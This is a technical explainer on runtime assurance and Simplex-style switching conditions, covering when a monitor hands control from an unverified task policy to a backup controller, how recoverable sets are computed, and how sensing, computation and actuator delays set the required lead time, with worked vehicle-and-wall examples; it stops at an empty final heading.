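# Switching conditions for handing control from a task policy to a backup controller

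## What a switching condition decides, and how it can fail

Many robots, vehicles and industrial plants run under two controllers. The first does the job well, but nobody has proved it safe. It may be a neural network, a new release of complicated control software, or a human pilot. The second is simpler, and engineers trust it because it does little more than keep the system safe, for example by braking, hovering or levelling the wings. A switching condition is the rule that determines when the second controller takes over and when the first gets control back. The general approach is called runtime assurance, meaning safety checks during operation, and its best-known design is the Simplex architecture of the 1990s.

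In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2022). A cockpit voice warning called out the altitude and then "pull up", to no effect. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft came out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At its earlier rate of descent, it would have fallen 3,000 feet in about three seconds. The case shows why a warning is not enough. Runtime assurance needs a backup and a switching condition, "not simply an alarm" (*Towards Safe World Models*, 2026).

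### The four parts and one decision cycle

Designs of this kind have four parts. The *system*, which control engineers call the plant, is the thing under control. The *task policy* does the job but has no proof of safety. The *backup controller* takes over to keep or restore safety. The *monitor* evaluates the switching condition and selects which controller acts.

In control theory, the *state* is the set of numbers that describes the system at one moment, such as a vehicle's position and speed. An *action* is what a controller commands at that moment, such as an acceleration. A *policy* is a rule that turns states into actions, so a controller is a policy too. A *constraint* is a condition on the state that must always hold, such as two aircraft staying at least 30 metres apart.

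In each decision cycle, sensors measure the state and the task policy proposes an action. In the basic algorithm that Hobbs and colleagues give, the monitor then computes the state that the action would lead to and checks whether the backup could still keep the system safe from there. If it could, the monitor passes the proposed action on unchanged; otherwise, it selects the backup's action. The motors or brakes then act on the selected command.

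The time between two evaluations is the *decision period*, and it can be very short. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, by Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), a neural network controls a real inverted pendulum, a pole that a motor must keep upright. A monitor runs every 2 milliseconds. It also checks that the network's latest output is fresh, because the pole can fall if an action is late, not only if it is wrong.

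### A vehicle and a wall

A vehicle drives straight towards a wall. Its state consists of its distance to the wall and its speed. The task policy may accelerate at up to 2 m/s². The brakes can slow the vehicle by at most 5 m/s², and the backup controller brakes at that rate until the vehicle stops. The constraint is that the vehicle must not touch the wall.

A switching condition that waits until the task policy breaks a constraint can act too late. For example, a vehicle 30 m from a wall and moving towards it at 20 m/s (72 km/h) has not yet broken any constraint. A vehicle that brakes at a constant rate *a* from speed *v* needs *v*²/(2*a*) metres to stop, so at 5 m/s² this one needs 400/10 = 40 m. Even if the backup starts immediately, the vehicle hits the wall at 10 m/s. Hobbs and colleagues give a more extreme example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which would need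 about 200 m to stop at the same braking rate.

The *allowed set* holds the states that currently break no constraint. The *recoverable set* holds the allowed states from which the backup, if it starts now, keeps the system in the allowed set forever. Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020) make the same distinction in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* and explain the gap by the inertia of physical systems. The recoverable set also depends on the backup. If worn brakes manage only 2.5 m/s², the vehicle needs 80 m to stop from 20 m/s, even though the road and the wall are the same. Few systems have such a simple formula for the recoverable set, and computing it is often the hard part of a design.

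A monitor that checks only whether the present state is recoverable can still switch too late. Suppose the vehicle is 42 m from the wall at 20 m/s, and the backup needs 40 m to stop it. The monitor finds this state recoverable and lets the task policy accelerate at 2 m/s² for a decision period of 0.1 seconds. At the next check the vehicle is just under 40 m from the wall at 20.2 m/s and needs 40.8 m to stop, so it will hit the wall at nearly 3 m/s even though both checks worked as intended. To prevent this, the monitor has to check the state that the proposed action leads to, or keep a margin wide enough to cover one period of the worst action.

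### Taking control and giving it back

The *handover condition* is the test that moves control from the task policy to the backup. In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022) require it to be true if the proposed action could bring the system into an unsafe state at any time during the next decision period, or leave it in an unrecoverable state at the end of that period. The first clause covers violations between two checks, such as a drone that crosses the corner of a no-fly zone and leaves before the next measurement. The second covers the vehicle at 42 m.

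A system that starts in a recoverable state then always stays safe. In each cycle, either the proposed action leaves the system recoverable, or the backup takes over while the system is still recoverable and, by definition, keeps it so. This argument doesn't depend on how the task policy works. It also holds if the condition triggers a switch in more cases than necessary, which, as far as the proof goes, only reduces performance.

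The *return condition* is the test that moves control back to the task policy, and the safety argument does not require one. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) points out that in traditional Simplex, once the backup takes control, it keeps it permanently. The vehicle would then stand 2 m from the wall until someone retrieved it. Auto GCAS returns control as soon as the aircraft will clear the terrain, and some other systems wait for a person to reset them.

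Designers make the return condition stricter than the mere absence of the handover condition. If control went back as soon as the handover condition became false, the task policy could immediately trigger another handover, and the two controllers would alternate rapidly, an effect known as chattering. Damare and colleagues and Phan and colleagues both hold that the choice of return condition does not affect safety. This is true provided that, as Phan and colleagues specify, no state satisfies both the return condition and the handover condition. Otherwise the monitor could give control back in the same cycle in which the task policy proposes to leave the recoverable set.

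The literature has several names for almost everything here:

| Term | Other names |
|---|---|
| Task policy | advanced, primary, performance or high-performance controller |
| Backup controller | baseline, safety, fallback or high-assurance controller; recovery policy |
| Monitor | decision module, safety monitor, runtime monitor |
| Handover condition | forward switching condition, activation condition |
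| Return condition | reverse switching condition, release condition |
| Allowed set | constraint set, admissible states |
| Recoverable set | safe set, recoverable region |

### Missed and needless handovers

A handover condition can fail in two ways. In a *missed handover*, the monitor leaves the task policy in control even though the policy's action takes the system out of the recoverable set. A late handover, in which the backup starts from a state from which it cannot recover, also counts as missed. Braking late still reduces the impact speed, and the vehicle at 30 m hits the wall at 10 m/s instead of 20 or more. In a *needless handover*, the monitor takes control from a task policy whose action would have kept the system recoverable. In statistical terms, a missed handover is a false negative (Type II error) and a needless handover is a false alarm (Type I error).

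Nesti and colleagues consider classifying an unsafe state as safe the more dangerous mistake, which seems right for a pendulum or a vehicle. An easy way to avoid it is to hand over early, but in the extreme case the backup prevents collisions by never letting the vehicle move.

Needless handovers can also do damage. The requirements for Auto GCAS were ranked: first do no harm, then do not interfere, then prevent collisions. The system must not start a recovery during landing or aerial refuelling, when a sudden pull-up could be worse than the threat. One pilot told researchers that a single false "fly-up" would probably make pilots switch the system off. It would then miss every needed handover, so in practice needless and missed handovers are not independent errors.

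Counting needless handovers requires an agreed standard for when a handover is due. The Auto GCAS designers based theirs on a 1995 study in which pilots flew at the ground at various speeds and angles and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers set a limit of 1.5 seconds, so a manoeuvre that starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment does not count as a nuisance. Lift designers, by contrast, accept many false alarms, because a door that closes on a person is unacceptable and one that reopens for nobody is an irritation.

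Even a correctly derived rule can fail, because the safety argument assumes that the measured state is the true one, the model predicts the next state well, the monitor finishes on time, and the backup performs as its designers assumed. Nesti and colleagues deliberately had their pendulum monitor test the present state without predicting the next one, because computing time was short and their estimate of the recoverable set was already cautious. They never saw this cause a failure in extensive experiments, which is encouraging, but the experiments covered only one pendulum and don't prove the method safe.

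Sensor faults are a worse problem, because a backup that acts on a false state can cause the accident it is meant to prevent. An F-16 with a failed navigation unit might roll upside down and fly into the ground while trying to recover. Auto GCAS therefore does not act while a subsystem it depends on has failed. Its designers accepted some missed handovers in these cases to rule out takeovers that could themselves cause a crash.

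### From software upgrades to learned policies

Simplex was developed for factories where changing the software was considered too risky. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a research department with a better production process and a line manager who did not want to adopt it, because the technician who wrote the control code had left and the last attempt to modify it had taken the whole process down. The standard safeguard, several identical computers that vote, does not help with upgrades. An upgrade to a minority of the computers is outvoted, while an upgrade to the majority takes effect even if it contains a bug.

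Simplex let new software run the plant while the system checked the plant's behaviour and kept a trusted safety controller ready. The new software could improve control but not make it worse. The team demonstrated Simplex on a personal computer that balanced an inverted pendulum, and invited the audience to insert bugs while it ran. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the design to a plasma deposition process from semiconductor manufacturing.

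Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains why the condition checks the state rather than the command. A user can safely run a fast, unverified sorting program because it is easy to check whether the list is in order and, if it is not, fall back on a slow, verified program. A steering command often can't be checked this way, but it is possible to work out whether the simple controller could still handle the resulting state. If it could, the command gets "the benefit of doubt". Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, whose elaborate normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that a secondary controller, based on the much older control laws of the 747, can handle.

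The argument doesn't depend on what the complex controller is, so it carried over to neural networks with little change. Phan and colleagues applied it to a rover and an artificial pancreas, and retrained the network while the backup was in charge. Damare and colleagues took a similar approach with a neural voltage controller on a simulated microgrid, and the switching kept the microgrid safe even under deliberate attacks on the neural network. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes Simplex for systems built on large pretrained models, and describes it as a way to separate capability from authority.

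Commercial driving systems have a similar layout. NVIDIA runs a learned driving system beside a classical safety system in the Mercedes-Benz CLA. According to TechInformed's *CES 2026 Nvidia's Jensen Huang unveils autonomous vehicle and robotics push* (2026), the company's chief executive said that an evaluator falls back on the simpler system when confidence is low. But confidence does not measure whether the car can still recover. A driving model can have low confidence with 200 m of clear road ahead, and high confidence 30 m from a wall at 20 m/s.

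Switching replaces the task policy's proposed action with the backup controller's. A filter instead modifies the proposed action only as much as safety requires, typically by computing the nearest safe action.

### The designer's decisions, in order

1. Find the recoverable states, because every later choice refers to the edge of that set.
2. Work out the *lead time*: how long before recovery becomes impossible the handover must start, given the delays in sensing, computing and braking.
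3. Choose the trigger. It may be a *time to violation* (the time until a constraint breaks if a stated behaviour continues), a prediction of the backup's path at run time, a learned estimate of risk, or a measure of uncertainty.
4. Write the return rule, strict enough to prevent chattering and loose enough that the task policy gets its job done.
5. Check the stability of the whole, since alternating between two controllers that each work well alone can still make a system unstable.
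6. Test the rule and set its thresholds, with separate counts for missed and needless handovers.

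## Which states the backup can still recover from

For the vehicle and the wall, the recoverable set follows directly from the stopping distance, which is *v*²/(2*b*) at speed *v* and braking rate *b*. A state is recoverable if the distance *d* to the wall is at least that long, for example 10 m at 10 m/s. Designers usually express such a set through a function *h* that is non-negative on the recoverable states and negative on all others. Here the function is

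*h*(*d*, *v*) = *d* − *v*²/(2*b*) if the vehicle is moving towards the wall (*v* > 0), and

*h*(*d*, *v*) = *d* if it is standing still or moving away.

The value of *h* is the gap that remains once the vehicle has stopped. At 50 m from the wall and 20 m/s, *h* is 10, so the vehicle would stop 10 m short of the wall. At 30 m and 20 m/s, *h* is −10, and the vehicle cannot stop in time. When *h* is zero, the vehicle stops just as it reaches the wall, so a real design adds a small buffer. Hobbs and colleagues give the same function, up to a factor of two, for a spacecraft that approaches an object and can brake with one unit of thrust.

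The function also shows how fast the task policy uses up its margin. While the vehicle brakes at the full rate, *h* stays constant because the stopping distance shrinks as fast as the distance to the wall. While the vehicle accelerates at a rate *a*, *h* falls at a rate of *v*(1 + *a*/*b*). At 20 m/s and 2 m/s², the vehicle loses 28 m of margin per second while covering only 20 m of road.

No controller could do better than full braking here, so the recoverable set equals the *viability kernel*, the largest set of states that any permitted controller could keep safe. Hobbs and colleagues work out a case in which the choice of backup matters. Their vehicle moves at a constant speed and can't stop, and its backup turns it steadily in one direction, so it travels in a circle. If it is heading straight for a wall, it needs one turning radius of space. If it is moving parallel to the wall, it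 needs two radii when the backup turns towards the wall and none when the backup turns away. A vehicle with both a left-turning and a right-turning backup could pick the better one each time.

### When a handover rule is correct

Damare and colleagues require the handover condition to be true if the proposed action could lead to an unsafe state within the next decision period η, or to an unrecoverable state at the end of that period. They prove that a system with such a rule stays safe forever if it starts in a recoverable state.

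For the proof, they cite *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates* by Yang, Islam and colleagues, which uses induction over the successive checks: if the state is recoverable at one check, it is recoverable at the next. While the task policy stays in control, the switching rule ensures this. After a handover, it holds because the backup would follow the same path if it started from any state along it, so each of those states is also recoverable.

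Yang and colleagues state that this proof assumes the monitor has access to the proposed action, the action stays constant for the whole period, and the hardware works. A monitor without access to the action must allow for the worst one, so it hands over control earlier.

For the vehicle, the correct rule fits in one formula. In a period η it covers *s* = *v*η + *a*η²/2 metres, and *h* falls by (1 + *a*/*b*)*s*. With a period of 0.1 seconds and an acceleration of 2 m/s², the monitor should hand over when

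*d* ≤ *v*²/10 + 0.14*v* + 0.014.

At 20 m/s this gives 42.8 m, so the vehicle that was 42 m from the wall in the earlier example now brakes in time. At 10 m/s it gives 11.4 m.

A simpler rule uses a fixed threshold ε and hands over when *h*(*x*) ≤ ε, where *x* is the present state. (Hobbs and colleagues print this test with the inequality reversed, which would put the backup in charge everywhere except near the edge, but their explanation makes clear that they mean ≤.) The threshold must cover the largest loss of margin possible in one period, which is about 2.8 m if the vehicle never exceeds 20 m/s. At 2 m/s the vehicle loses only 0.3 m per period, so a fixed threshold takes control while it still has almost ten times the margin it needs. Delays in sensing and braking increase the margin needed under either rule.

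For most systems no exact formula gives the change of *h* over one period, so Damare and colleagues approximate it with a Taylor polynomial, which extrapolates from the present value of *h* and its rates of change. They subtract an upper bound on the error, and the backup takes over if the result is zero or less. The error bound holds only within the system's normal operating limits, so the backup also takes over when the state could cross one of those limits within a period.

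They tested the rule on their simulated microgrid with a deliberately bad controller that kept raising the voltage. On average, the backup took over at 0.4921 kV, against a limit of 0.4944 kV, about three periods of 3.2 milliseconds before the violation. They conclude that the rule is not overly cautious, which seems fair, although the gap between the average switching voltage and the limit is about a sixth of the permitted rise. The rule checks the prediction only at the end of the period, so it would miss a value of *h* that dips below zero and recovers between two checks. The proof doesn't cover that case, but with periods of 3.2 milliseconds it probably makes no difference.

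### Computing the set in advance

The theorem still holds if the designer knows only part of the recoverable set, as long as the backup can keep the system safe from every state in that part. It no longer holds if the estimate includes states from which the backup fails. Designers therefore want methods that underestimate the set rather than overestimate it, even though leaving out recoverable states causes needless handovers.

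A **Lyapunov function** *V* is an energy-like quantity that decreases along every trajectory under the backup, so a system that starts with *V* ≤ *c* keeps *V* ≤ *c* forever. The designer therefore looks for the largest *c* for which all states with *V* ≤ *c* lie in the allowed set.

Hobbs and colleagues show this for a mass on a damped spring, with position *x*₁ and speed *x*₂, both of which must stay between −1 and 1. The acceleration is −*x*₁ − *x*₂, and the Lyapunov function is *V* = 1.2*x*₁² + 0.2*x*₁*x*₂ + 1.1*x*₂². Its rate of change is −0.2*x*₁² − 2*x*₂², which is negative everywhere except at rest in the centre. The states with *V* ≤ 1 form an ellipse inside the allowed square. The ellipse covers about 69% of the square, but by direct calculation the mass stays within its limits when it starts from about 94% of the square. The ellipse misses much of the rest because it doesn't reach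 into the corners.

For a linear system, *V* is easy to find. Writing *V* = *x*ᵀ*Px* with an unknown matrix *P* turns the requirement that *V* falls into a *linear matrix inequality*, a condition in which *P* appears only linearly. Standard solvers handle these inequalities quickly and can maximise the size of the ellipse at the same time. According to Yang and colleagues, this was the earliest method for computing Simplex switching conditions, and it requires a linear plant and a linear backup.

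An ellipse can fit badly, as in the wall example. If its centre is a parking position 20 m from the wall, it can't extend more than 40 m from the wall, because it is symmetric and must not cross the wall. It therefore leaves out a vehicle standing still 50 m from the wall. A Lyapunov function also proves that the system settles at one point, which is more than safety requires, since a vehicle doesn't need to return to its parking position to avoid a wall.

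**Barrier certificates.** A barrier certificate drops the demand that the system settle anywhere. It is a function *h* that is negative on all unsafe states, non-negative on the states where the system may start, and unable to fall through zero while the backup is in control. Damare and colleagues write the last condition as

∇*h* · *f* + σ(*h*) ≥ 0,

where ∇*h* · *f* is the rate of change of *h* under the backup and σ is an increasing function with σ(0) = 0. So *h* may fall while it is positive, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero, and at zero it can't fall at all. The vehicle's *h* satisfies the condition on every recoverable state, because full braking keeps it constant.

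The usual way to find a certificate is *sum-of-squares* optimisation. The designer makes *h* a polynomial with unknown coefficients, and a solver looks for coefficients that make certain expressions sums of squares, which can never be negative. The dynamics must be polynomial or be rewritten exactly as polynomials. The certificates grow quickly with the size of the system. For microgrids with one, two and three power sources, Damare and colleagues' certificates had 41, 67 and 92 terms. They also implemented a method that trains a small neural network as the certificate, checks it with an exact optimiser, and trains it further on any counterexample.

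Yang and colleagues found certificates for two small systems in under two seconds each. Rounding errors can make the solver return wrong answers, so they checked each certificate with Z3, a separate logic solver. For a water tank whose level had to stay between 0 and 11, the certificate covered levels from 0.04 to 10.97. The other system, a car that has to halt at a stop sign, is nearly the same as the wall problem. With the sign at position 11.3, they could find a certificate only by treating the sign as if it stood 1.3 units closer to the car. The stopping distance of a car that simply brakes has an exact formula, so the search method presumably accounts for most of that 1.3.

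**Hamilton-Jacobi reachability.** This method aims to compute the viability kernel itself. Let ℓ(*x*) be the safety margin in state *x*, for example the distance to the wall. The *value function* at *x* is the smallest margin that will occur from *x* onward under the best possible control and the worst possible disturbances, such as wind or slope. The controller can keep the system safe starting from exactly those states where the value function is non-negative. For the vehicle without disturbances, the value function is *h*, because the smallest distance to the wall is the gap left after full braking.

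In general, the value function solves a partial differential equation, which computers usually solve on a grid of states. With 100 grid points per variable, the vehicle's two variables need 10,000 points. A drone model with twelve variables would need 10²⁴, which no computer can store. Designers then simplify the model and treat what they leave out as a disturbance, but allowing for the worst case of a large disturbance makes the set of recoverable states small again. Learned approximations of the value function can handle more variables, but without the guarantee.

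Recoverable states can also be estimated by experiment. In *Switching Controllers Based on Neural Network Estimates of Stability Regions*, Ferreira and Krogh trained neural networks for the original Simplex system to classify states as recoverable or not. They started each controller from many states and recorded whether it reached a small region known to be good or ended up in a bad one. The approach needs no model of the system, and with reasonable training its estimates were much less conservative than those of most other methods. They tuned the classifier until it made no mistakes on the training and validation data, but that is weak evidence that it classifies untested states correctly.

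### Several backups on a delivery robot

Reachability analysis can also run forwards, following a whole block of states through time under the backup and checking that none becomes unsafe. At each step the software encloses the true set in a simple shape, such as a box, and carries the whole box into the next step, including the corners that lie outside the true set. This *wrapping effect* makes the enclosure grow with time. Yang and colleagues point out that recoverability concerns an unlimited time, so the enclosure often grows until the calculation becomes useless.

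*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, October 2026) presents a way to avoid the unlimited horizon. The robot delivers parcels on pavements and must stay within 1 m of its planned path. The state is its sideways distance from the path and its heading error. The backup is a simple path tracker that steers towards a point ahead and slows down in bends.

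The certification has two stages:

1. Find a small ellipse of states around the path in which the backup provably pulls the robot towards the path, whatever the curvature of the path within a given range. The proof uses *contraction*, the property that neighbouring trajectories move closer together over time.
2. Take a block of states outside the ellipse and follow it forwards under the backup for up to 3.5 seconds. If the whole block stays within 1 m of the path and ends up inside the ellipse, every state in it counts as recoverable. Otherwise, split the block and try the halves, down to a fixed limit.

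The backup's behaviour inside the ellipse is already proved, so the reachability analysis only needs to cover a few seconds of motion. To limit the wrapping effect, it encloses the sets in *Taylor models*, polynomials with a small error interval, which follow curved shapes better than boxes do. The resulting set is somewhat smaller than the recoverable set, because the robot must also return to the path. Certifying one version of the backup took about 100 minutes on a laptop.

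A sharp left bend and a sharp right bend endanger the robot in different states. A set of recoverable states that is valid for both bends is small, so Jäger and colleagues compute a separate set for each narrow range of curvature. While the robot drives, the monitor intersects only the sets for the curvatures on the stretch ahead. Safety therefore depends on the curvature estimate, which comes from fitting a circle to nearby points of the path. A fit over many points can underestimate a sudden bend and cause a missed handover, while a fit over few points reacts to noise and causes needless handovers. Jäger and colleagues chose many points for the physical robot.

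They also use two backups, chosen from 24 versions. One drives at 1 m/s and has the largest certified set, and the other drives at 1.5 m/s and has a smaller set but recovers faster. In each cycle, the monitor predicts the state the proposed action leads to and checks whether any backup's certified set contains it. If one does, the task policy stays in control and the monitor stores that backup. If none does, the stored backup takes over. The previous check established that this backup can recover from the current state. During a recovery, the monitor may switch to a backup that recovers faster but never to a slower one, so control can't alternate endlessly between backups.

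Jäger and colleagues first simulated the robot with the same equations they had used for the certificates. In each of 1,000 runs per set-up, a fault inverted the steering for three seconds. The monitor checked only one 50-millisecond period ahead, and the robot never strayed more than 0.982 m from the path, as the theorem predicts. With both backups available, the robot was on average 0.439 m off the path when the backup took over, compared with 0.406 m for the slow backup alone and 0.392 m for the fast one. A second backup therefore let the task policy go another 3 to 5 cm off the path before the switch, a modest gain for the extra certification.

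These equations assume that the wheels never slip and that the robot reaches a commanded speed instantly. Jäger and colleagues ran the same logic in Gazebo, a physics simulator, with wheel slip and sensor noise, and on the real robot. A look-ahead of one period failed badly in both, so they changed the monitor to assume that the task policy's action would continue for 5, 10 or 15 periods and to test the state at the end. The table gives the largest deviation from circular paths in metres, where anything above 1 m is a violation. The Gazebo runs used one circle and one backup at a time, and the robot drove circles of three sizes.

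| Look-ahead | Gazebo, worse of the two backups | Robot, slow backup | Robot, fast backup | Robot, both backups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 period (0.05 s) | 3.28 | 11.44 | 9.46 | 10.82 |
| 5 periods (0.25 s) | 1.22 | 1.69 | 2.31 | 1.96 |
| 10 periods (0.5 s) | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.11 |
| 15 periods (0.75 s) | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.58 |

In simulation, the robot appeared safe with a look-ahead of 10 periods. On the real robot, each backup used alone kept to the limit in all of its interventions (86 in total across the backups), but the combination violated it in 3 of 43. These violations happened when the monitor switched directly to the fast backup during a recovery. Combining the backups had enlarged the recoverable set in theory, but it made the real robot less safe at this setting. Only a look-ahead of 15 periods was enough for every arrangement.

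The decision took only 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst over 81,749 cycles, within a period of 50 milliseconds. The longest measured time was nearly 150 times the average, and other cycles could take longer. Jäger and colleagues call for a formal timing analysis.

Finally, Jäger and colleagues tested a neural network, trained to imitate a human operator, on an urban test track. With a look-ahead of 12 periods (0.6 seconds), the robot stayed within 0.42 m of the path in three runs, and the backup took over about once per run, for roughly a second. The result is encouraging, although three runs are very few. More importantly, the look-ahead was chosen by trial and error. The certificate assumes a robot that doesn't slip, so the margin for the real robot depends on those trials. Jäger and colleagues suggest including wheel slip, actuator delay and acceleration limits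 in the offline analysis, which would justify the margin better but also make the certified sets smaller.

### Designing the backup to meet a deadline

So far, the designer has worked out the recoverable set of a fixed backup. Adhikary and Dey (February 2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, design the backup itself. It has to bring the system from anywhere in its recoverable set back to a smaller preferred region before a deadline, and the recoverable set should be as large as possible.

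They first translate the deadline into a rate. If the backup acts *k* times before the deadline, the Lyapunov function must shrink at every step by at least the fraction

α = 1 − (*r*/*R*)^(2/*k*),

where *r* is the shortest distance from the centre to the edge of the preferred region and *R* is the longest distance to the edge of the safe region. The exponent contains a 2 because *V* grows with the square of the distance. For example, if *r* is 0.4 times *R* and the backup acts every 20 milliseconds, a deadline of 2 seconds requires *V* to fall by 1.8% per step, and a deadline of 1 second requires 3.6%. Linear matrix inequalities then express both this rate and the demand that the ellipse fit inside the safe region, and a solver finds the backup with the largest ellipse in about 0.4 seconds. They repeat this for several sampling periods, so that the monitor can choose a backup that acts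 less often when the processor is busy.

A tighter deadline leaves fewer sampling periods for which a backup can be found. For an aircraft's pitch control, the solver found backups for nine sampling periods with a deadline of 2.5 seconds, but for only five with a deadline of 1 second. For an inverted pendulum, it found them for eight at 2.5 seconds and three at 2 seconds. At 1 second it still returned backups for the pendulum, but their recoverable sets were too small to use.

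All of these results come from simulations of linearised models, which are accurate only near one operating point. The formula for α assumes that the distance from the centre shrinks at the same rate as *V*. In a long, thin ellipse the distance can shrink more slowly, so the deadline isn't strictly guaranteed. The optimisation also has no limit on actuator force. In the example of the vehicle and the wall, some allowed states are unrecoverable only because braking is limited, and a design without that limit would imply that the vehicle can stop from 20 m/s within a metre. Designers who use this method should add the actuator limits before relying on the ellipse.

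### Constraints that change during operation

Recoverable sets computed in advance assume that the constraints stay the same. If someone leaves a pallet 10 m in front of the wall, *h* immediately drops by 10 m everywhere, and a vehicle that had 6 m to spare is now in an unrecoverable state. A vehicle that had 15 m to spare can still recover, but the monitor will act too late unless someone updates *h*.

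For the vehicle, the update is a subtraction. For a system with a computed ellipse, redesigning the backup on the spot is slow, so *Emergency-Brake Simplex* (Shen and Wang, 2025) keeps the backup as it is and moves its *reference state*, the state towards which it steers the system. The ellipse moves with it. The method looks for a new reference state whose ellipse, drawn just large enough to contain the present state, lies entirely within the new constraints. It prefers the reference state closest to the present state, because a small ellipse leaves the most room for further changes.

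In their simulations, this was between 100 and 10,000 times faster than redesigning the controller. With a time limit of 1.5 seconds, it succeeded in 49% of cases and left the rest without a guarantee, while redesign never finished in time. Their method assumes a linear system and flat constraint boundaries, and the present state must still satisfy the new constraints. A designer who expects obstacles to appear can avoid part of the problem by simulating the backup's path from the present state in every cycle, against the constraints that apply at that moment, instead of storing the set.

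## How much lead time the backup needs

On a real vehicle, the lead time has to cover the sum of three delays: the 0.1 seconds between checks, the age of the state estimate when it reaches the monitor, and the time the brakes take to reach full force. The handover rule for the vehicle and the wall has so far allowed only for the first.

Larsen and Zimmermann (2025), in *You May Delay, but Time Will Not*, list the usual sources. Object recognition and noise filtering take time, motors and hydraulics respond slowly, data has to travel, and less urgent tasks wait for more urgent ones. For a switching condition, the delays occur in this order:

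| Delay | How to measure it | Vehicle and wall |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing and estimation: a sensor takes a reading and software works out the state | Time from the reading to the finished estimate | 0.1 s |
| Waiting: the danger arises just after a check | The decision period itself | 0.1 s |
| Computation: the monitor evaluates the condition and the backup computes its action | Run time on the vehicle's own computer under full load | 0.05 s |
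| Communication: data moves between programs and computers | Time stamps at both ends | none (one program) |
| Actuator build-up: the brakes approach full force | Deceleration after a sudden brake command | 0.25 s |

The total is 0.5 seconds. At 10 m/s the vehicle needs 10 m to stop. If the task policy accelerates at 2 m/s² throughout the half second, the vehicle first covers 5.25 m and reaches 11 m/s. From there it needs another 12.1 m, which makes 17.35 m in all. For a total delay *T*, the backup has to take over when

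*d* ≤ *v*²/(2*b*) + (1 + *a*/*b*)(*vT* + *aT*²/2),

and with these numbers the right-hand side is *v*²/10 + 0.7*v* + 0.35. At 20 m/s it comes to 54.35 m instead of 40 m.

This is slightly pessimistic because it treats the vehicle as accelerating while the braking force builds up. If the motor cuts out as soon as the brakes begin to act, about 16.1 m is enough at 10 m/s.

*Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network* (Weng and Yun, 2026) uses a simpler formula, *v*²/(2*b*) + *vL*, where *L* is the delay. It gives 15 m here, 2.35 m too little, because it assumes that the speed stays constant during the delay.

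They also tested in a simulator how added delay affects a neural network that drives from camera images. With delays of up to 100 milliseconds, it completed more than 91% of routes. At 200 milliseconds it completed fewer than 9% and collided on at least 83%. At delays of 100 milliseconds or more, they also lengthened the control period, so the test doesn't separate the effect of old data from that of less frequent decisions. The backup's lead time needs to cover both.

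### Measuring the delays

Engineers usually model brakes as a *first-order lag*, in which the gap between the commanded and actual deceleration shrinks by about 63% every time constant. In *Low Cost, Open-Source Testbed to Enable Full-Sized Automated Vehicle Research* (2017), a driver took a full-sized car over flat asphalt at 5 to 25 mph, and the team calculated a time constant of 0.3 seconds from the deceleration curves. *Delay-aware Robust Control for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes the same kind of test for a simulated car's steering, which fits a curve to the response to a sudden command.

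*Real-Time GPU-Accelerated Monte Carlo Evaluation of Safety-Critical AEB Systems Under Uncertainty* (2026), a study of automatic emergency braking, also uses this lag model and notes that the lag adds significantly to the stopping distance. In this model, a time constant τ lengthens the stop by *v*τ − *b*τ²/2. At 10 m/s, a time constant of 0.3 seconds adds 2.8 m and a plain delay of 0.3 seconds adds 3 m, so a designer can budget for the time constant as if it were a plain delay.

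In other models, the braking force rises at a constant rate. The reference driver in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) waits for a reaction time and then increases its deceleration by 12.65 m/s² every second. It reaches 5 m/s² after 0.4 seconds, but this gradual rise adds only about as much stopping distance as a 0.2-second delay without braking, since the car is already slowing during the rise.

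Communication delay is easy to underestimate. *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports measurements from a full-scale vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system. Passing data on took much longer than computation in the preprocessing and planning stages, and about as long in perception. The paper's faster transport method saved an average of 232 milliseconds between perception and decision, almost half of the time budget in the wall example.

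The safest measurement covers the whole processing chain. In *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) time driving models from the newest camera frame to the finished plan, on the vehicle's own hardware in its normal operating state. They treat the neural network's run time alone as a lower bound, which can show that a model is too slow but not that it is fast enough. On their test vehicle, the end-to-end time ruled out the two models with the highest benchmark scores, and neither completed a trip. A monitor that depends on a large perception model needs the same end-to-end timing.

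Designers can also calculate an upper bound on the reaction time. Many robots run on ROS 2, a software framework in which separate tasks pass messages. *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (2026) defines two measures for a chain of these tasks. The *maximum reaction time* is the longest time from an external event to the system's response, and the *maximum data age* is the longest time back from an action to the reading that caused it. *Bridging the Gap between ROS 2 and Classical Real-Time Scheduling* (2024) notes that the two are equivalent and bounds them by adding the periods and worst-case response times of all tasks in the chain. For example, three tasks that each run every 50 milliseconds and respond within 20 have a bound of 210 milliseconds, of which the response times account for only 60.

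Most of the lead time can go to waiting for the next scheduled action. *Taming the Agentic RAN* (2026) describes AI agents that manage a mobile phone network and act only every 5 seconds. Writing a new setting into the base station took a median of 265 milliseconds and at most 339 over 750 measurements. The paper puts the whole loop at roughly 7 seconds, including about 1 second for observation. The agents' 5-second period accounts for most of that delay, so a faster base station would barely shorten the loop, although the paper calls the writing step the bottleneck.

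### Worst cases and missed deadlines

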